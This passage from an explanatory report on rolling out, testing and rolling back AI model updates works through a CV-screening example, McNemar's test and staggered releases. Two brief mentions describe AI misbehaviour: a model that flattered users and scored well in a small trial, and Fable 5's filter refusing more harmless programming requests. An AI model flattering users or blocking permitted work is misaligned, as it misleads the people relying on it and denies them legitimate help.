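In the hiring example, the update changed who got six interviews a week at each of twenty employers. Suppose the provider releases it to one employer in the first week, five in the second and all twenty in the third. If somebody spots a fault in the first week, six interviews will have gone to different people, compared with 120 interviews if all twenty employers had received the update at once. If nobody spots it for three weeks, the total is 156 instead of 360.

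The smaller figure depends on somebody noticing the fault quickly. CrowdStrike would have seen crashes within minutes, but a single employer could need about 20 weeks to notice a two-point rise in its error rate, so the first stage would end before anyone noticed. A provider can measure refusals, malformed answers and complaints in a small group much sooner, so staging works well for those faults, but not for faults that users like. For example, OpenAI's small trial of its flattering model in April 2025 made the model look better than it was.

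Providers also have to decide how to divide traffic between the old and new versions of a model. If they divide it by request, both versions will score people applying for the same job. For example, if 5% of requests go to a new version that marks everyone three points lower, five applicants in every 100 will lose three points by chance, and someone near the cutoff could miss out on an interview. Dividing by customer keeps each shortlist on one version, but the customers who go first carry more of the risk, so a fair scheme would rotate which customers go first.

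A longer trial can catch faults that take time to appear, such as the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions left idle for an hour. It doesn't help if the tests don't cover the fault. Anthropic tested its April 2026 word limits for several weeks and still missed the harm they caused. CrowdStrike had run four earlier sets of rules of the same type without trouble since the spring, but none of them had used the 21st value.

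Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it plans longer trials and gradual releases for changes that might make Claude less capable. These measures take computing power and engineers' time, and they delay good updates as well as bad ones.

### Keeping an old version ready

A provider can roll back an update only if it still has the old version and the computers to run it. In late August 2025 Anthropic upgraded the software that runs its models, and Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers for 56.5 hours until the company rolled the upgrade back. Willison (2025) quotes a notice in which Anthropic said it had since found the same problem in Opus 4.0 and was still rolling back the upgrade for that model. A provider may therefore need to fix each affected model separately, even when it knows the cause.

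Keeping old snapshots available for years is more expensive than keeping one for an emergency. The weights take up little storage, but a snapshot that must be available immediately needs chips set aside for it, however few people use it. Suppose the smallest machine that can hold a model costs £20 an hour, or about £175,000 a year. That is £175 each if 1,000 suppliers still want the old version, but £17,500 each if only ten do. Providers could charge for this, and a supplier with a medical or lending product might pay. A provider could also keep old versions switched off and start them on request, which would be enough for suppliers rechecking past decisions but not for those still using the old version to make new ones.

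Old snapshots also keep their faults, so a provider that serves ten versions has to fix a security flaw in all ten or leave some customers exposed.

### Knowing which systems call which model

Deployers have fewer options than providers, and pinning a model snapshot takes the least effort. They will still have to migrate when the provider retires the snapshot, and will then need to know which of their systems used it. Serious Insights' *LLM Model Update Risk Management*, a checklist by a technology analyst, recommends an inventory of every workflow that calls a model, listing the model version, prompts, settings, data sources, fallback and person responsible for each.

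The list also lets an organisation spend its testing budget where mistakes matter. A tool that suggests advertising slogans may need a quick look after an update, while one that approves invoices needs a full trial. For the twenty employers, the hard part is getting the information. Each has to ask its supplier which model the product uses. The supplier might switch models within a month, so the employer has to ask again later unless the contract requires the supplier to report changes.

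### Tests that an update must pass

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and colleagues, April 2026) describes a way to use such tests. The deployer writes a *production contract*, a list of measurable rules for the model's behaviour. The deployer then groups test cases by what could go wrong, runs each case several times, and scores each group separately. A *compatibility gate* compares the scores with the contract and sends the update for review if any group falls short. In the paper's example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, produce the right format every time, and have no security violations.

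For a CV-screening supplier, the groups might be career changers, people with gaps in employment and nurses with foreign certificates. Separate scores matter because an average can hide a large drop in accuracy for a small group. Suppose a test set of 500 CVs includes 20 from such nurses, and eight of those 20 are scored correctly before the update but wrongly after it. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by 1.6 percentage points, but accuracy for the nurses falls by 40 points.

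Chishti and colleagues tried the framework only in their small comparison of Claude models, which they ran by hand through the web interface. Code for databases and logins stayed mostly stable, while output for tasks that required JSON changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra information. This is reasonable evidence that testing by category can find differences between models. However, they did not put the gates into a working product or measure whether the gates prevented any harm. The web interface may also behave differently from the API that deployers use.

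A gate also can't stop an update that the provider makes without giving customers a choice. In that case, Chishti and colleagues propose changing the prompt or workflow, or switching to a fallback, and then testing again.

They chose their pass marks by intuition and regard finding better ones as an open problem. If a test requires the correct format in all 500 cases, a model that gets the format right 99.9% of the time would still fail about 39% of the time. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a supplier checks 20 groups and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

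### Comparing two versions on the same cases

A supplier can learn more from a limited number of cases by testing both versions on the same ones. Suppose it uses 500 CVs with known answers, and the old version gets 450 right and the new one 438. If each version had been tested on a different set of CVs, chance would produce a gap this large about 23% of the time, and the supplier would probably dismiss it.

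With the same CVs, the supplier can see what happened to each.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 432 | 18 |
| Old version wrong | 6 | 44 |

The 476 cases on which both versions did equally well reveal nothing about which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the remaining 24 would be as likely to have improved as to have got worse, like a coin toss. The expected number that got worse would then be 12, with a standard deviation of √(24 × ½ × ½), or 2.45. The actual number, 18, is 2.45 standard deviations above that. *McNemar's test* squares this distance:

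(18 − 6)² ÷ (18 + 6) = 144 ÷ 24 = 6.0

The p-value is about 0.014, so equally good versions would produce a difference this large about once in 70 tests. An exact coin-toss calculation gives about 0.023. Either figure is a good reason to hold the update back and read the 18 CVs. Random variation between runs can hide a real difference, but it doesn't undermine the test, because it should push cases equally in both directions. Running each CV several times and taking the most common answer reduces this variation.

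The test measures only whether one version is better overall. If 12 cases got worse and 12 improved, the statistic would be zero, although 24 applicants would have different results. A supplier that wants to know which applicants are worse off also has to look at the individual cases.

At 4p a CV, running both versions once on 500 CVs would cost £40. Preparing the known answers costs far more. If an expert takes ten minutes to judge each CV, the full set takes 83 hours, and the supplier has to revise it as jobs and qualifications change. Suppliers could split the cost of a shared set, but they would then all miss the same errors.

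Test cases also need to resemble real use. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, traced a fault in the programming tool Pi to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. They wrote correct file edits but added invented fields to the requests, so Pi rejected the edits. Older Claude models didn't do this. A short, fresh prompt never triggered the fault, but continuing one user's long session triggered it around 20% of the time. A supplier that tested only short prompts would have missed it.

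Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models with software that tolerates such mistakes, which is plausible but unproven. The failures disappeared in Ronacher's tests when a strict setting was turned on, which stops the model from choosing any token that would break the required format.

### When a firm moved from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5

*When Claude changed, everything changed*, published by the technology news site VentureBeat, describes a team that changed models and had trouble changing back. The Executive Brief's *Sonnet 4.5 broke a JSON contract in production* appears to summarise the same account. The team had built a system that turned plain-English requests, such as one for sales in the Northeast from January to March, into business reports. For each request, the model would return a JSON object with three fields: a description of the request, the service to call, and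 the filters to send, such as dates and region.

The system had worked without trouble after upgrades from Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7 and then to 4. After the team moved to Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes put the filters in the description and left the filter field empty. The software then requested data without specifying dates or a region. Some users got an error, while others got sales for every region and all time. Those who got the sales data might not have realised that it was wrong. The model also began to ask clarifying questions, which the system could not pass on.

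The team went back to Sonnet 4. But between deploying Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, it had added connections to other services, which it had tested with the newer model. It had to retest each one with the older model, under pressure. A rollback is therefore quickest if a deployer makes few other changes before an upgrade or tests new features on both versions. Both precautions slow down the deployer's other work.

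The prompt had never said that the description must be ordinary prose without filters, though earlier models had written it that way. The team then treated a few hundred tests as the real specification and rejected any model or prompt that failed them. A rule requiring dates in the filter field of every sales request would have caught the empty filters before users did. Nobody had thought to test for filters in the description, and any list of tests can miss failures that nobody anticipated.

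The Executive Brief is a secondhand account that doesn't name the firm or give the share of requests that went wrong. It is good evidence of how a migration can fail, but it provides no evidence of how often this happens.

Going back to Sonnet 4 was also only a temporary fix, because Anthropic has since retired both versions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Sonnet 5.5 Ships With Breaking API Changes* (2026), Sonnet 5.5 rejects five kinds of request that Sonnet 5 accepted. As Cornelißen notes in *Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), a deployer therefore can't upgrade just by changing the model name. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5.5 as over 30% faster and up to 30% cheaper per task, and a deployer that stays on an old version gives up such savings.

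### Fallback models need their own tuning

A *fallback model* takes over when the usual model fails or gets worse. Adding one may take a few lines of code, but the existing prompts and cutoffs suit the usual model. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores above 70, and 30 in 100 applicants pass with the usual model. With a stricter fallback, only 18 might pass. Lowering the cutoff to 66 could bring the number back to 30, but they may not be the same 30 people. The supplier has to check the fallback's choices on stored CVs, and repeat the check whenever it changes its prompt or either model changes.

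One developer tried to test a fallback model before an emergency. According to an account from the publisher O'Reilly, a programmer named Gene feared that a project built with Claude Fable 5 would be unusable with the less capable Opus. Gene planned to have Fable write documentation and answer keys, then give Opus only those and the code, and see whether it passed. Gene was about a day into the ten-day plan when the US government ordered Fable suspended on 12 June 2026.

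Switching models in an emergency can take less time than a planned upgrade. In *I Ship Slower Than the Models Change*, Bartak (2026) reports that switching took one day after a government ban removed a model overnight, while a voluntary move to a new version took a month. Bartak runs a small software company, Orbyt Labs, and larger companies may have different results. If Bartak's results are typical, a deployer that prepares only for outages is overlooking upgrades, which take longer.

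Serious Insights suggests running a new model in *shadow mode*, where it processes real requests but nobody acts on its answers. A supplier could run its fallback model this way on one CV in 20. That would add about 5% to its model bill if the prices are similar, and would show how much the two models disagree before the supplier needs to switch. Applicants' data would also go to a second company, and the supplier might have to disclose this. Even if the fallback is from another provider, the two models may still share many mistakes.

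### Adopting an update on different dates

The measures above can work for a single company. The twenty employers could also limit their combined risk if their suppliers adopted each update on different dates. With the employers split into four groups of five, a bad update would at first change 30 interviews a week instead of 120, and the employers still on the old version would serve as a comparison group.

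The provider would need to leave enough time between groups to detect a change in the error rate. If the update raises the rate from 10% to 12% and each employer receives 100 applications a week, the difference between the first five employers and the other fifteen would take about six weeks to reach three standard errors. A two-month gap would be long enough, but the last group would get the update six months after the first, and the provider might have replaced the model by then.

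Most suppliers would rather let others receive an update first. If CrowdStrike's customers all chose to receive updates late, the late group would become the first group and nobody would be safer. A provider could assign the order at random, rotate it, or offer a discount to those who go first. Somebody would also have to collect the results from suppliers, who may not want to share them with competitors. The provider is best placed to set the dates, but it would have to run both the old and new versions until every supplier had switched.

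Updating on different dates does not help with a mistake that both versions share. Employers could limit the effect of such a mistake by leaving some decisions to chance. Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) that allocating scarce places fairly with machine learning often requires some randomness.

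Suppose 100 people apply to the same twenty employers, and each employer interviews the top 30 from a shared ranking. The same 30 people get every interview. If each employer instead interviews the top 20 and independently draws the other ten at random from those ranked 21st to 50th, each person in the draw has a one-in-three chance at each employer. The chance of not being drawn by any of the twenty is (2/3)^20, or 0.03%, so all 50 people will almost certainly get at least one interview.

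The people ranked 21st to 30th lose a guaranteed interview, and the employers may lose some good candidates. If half of those ten would do well in the job, compared with 40% of those ranked 31st to 50th, the ten interviews in the lottery would go to 4.3 suitable people on average instead of five. That loss is small if the scores near the cutoff are unreliable. The draw wouldn't help a nurse whom the shared model ranks 80th, and a wider draw that included her would lose more suitable candidates. Each employer must also hold its own draw, because if the software used the same random numbers everywhere, the same ten people would win interviews at all twenty employers.

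### Why a fast update for everyone can be better

Most of these measures slow updates down, which can do harm. Suppose a provider fixes the error that undervalues the nurse's foreign certificate. If it updates all twenty employers at once, the error ends that day. If the suppliers adopt the new version one a week, the last employer keeps the old one for 19 weeks, and the twenty employers use it for a combined 190 weeks. With two affected nurses applying to each employer every week, the old version wrongly marks down 380 applications. Some suppliers would pin the old version until the provider retired it, which would raise that number.

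The case for fast updates is even stronger for security. Attackers can look for customers who still have a flaw, so one slow customer can put other people's data at risk. Meyers told Congress that CrowdStrike's customers get "community immunity", because stopping an attack on one customer helps the company protect the others. CrowdStrike had an obvious interest in defending fast updates two months after the crash, but the reasoning is sound, and the company kept sending rules quickly after it started to stage them. An AI provider that finds a new way around its model's safeguards is in a similar position.

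Central updates also reach organisations that have no staff to test anything or don't know which model they use, and they avoid duplicated work. If twenty suppliers each spent a month on an upgrade, as Bartak did, the total would be 20 months of work.

A short trial can do more harm than good. Suppose a provider tries its repair to the scoring of nurses at one employer for a week before releasing it to the other nineteen. If the repair works, it saves two nurses a week at each employer from a wrong score, so the delay leaves 38 nurses with wrong scores. If it backfires, it wrongly rejects two extra people a week at each employer for the four weeks the provider takes to fix it, so releasing it everywhere at once would harm 152 people at those nineteen employers. Even if the trial were certain to reveal the fault, it would be worth the delay only if the chance of failure were above 20%. If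 the trial had only a 50% chance of revealing the fault, the chance of failure would have to be above a third.

A trial before full release is easier to justify when an update fixes nothing urgent. A new writing style or a cheaper router doesn't correct wrong scores for nurses, so waiting a week does applicants little harm, and even a small chance that the update is harmful justifies a trial. The trial can also be short if faults would appear immediately. CrowdStrike could have learned that its file crashed computers by testing it on a few for an hour.

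| Kind of change | How fast? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against an attack already under way | Hours, with a very short first stage | Attackers can target whoever lacks it |
| Return to a version that recently worked | As fast as possible, with notice | Its behaviour is known, though some customers may have adapted to the new version |
| Repair of a known bias | Days, after tests on affected and unaffected people | Each week of delay harms people, but new training can move other scores |
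| New weights with no urgent repair | Weeks or months, at the deployer's choice | Deployers can test first, and faults may be hard to see |
| Cheaper or faster serving, or a new style | Weeks, in stages | Waiting costs mainly money or convenience |

Many updates mix several of these. An updated model might fix the nurse's score, write more briefly and count gaps in employment more heavily. Providers can make the choice easier by releasing urgent fixes separately, though this isn't always possible when a fix requires training. Even a narrow fix can have side effects, as when Fable 5's new filter blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests.

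For a mixed update, a provider could make the new version the default immediately and let deployers return to the old one for, say, 60 days. Employers that never test anything would get the fix, and suppliers that found a problem could switch back. The provider would pay to run two versions, and suppliers that switched back would still give some nurses the old score.
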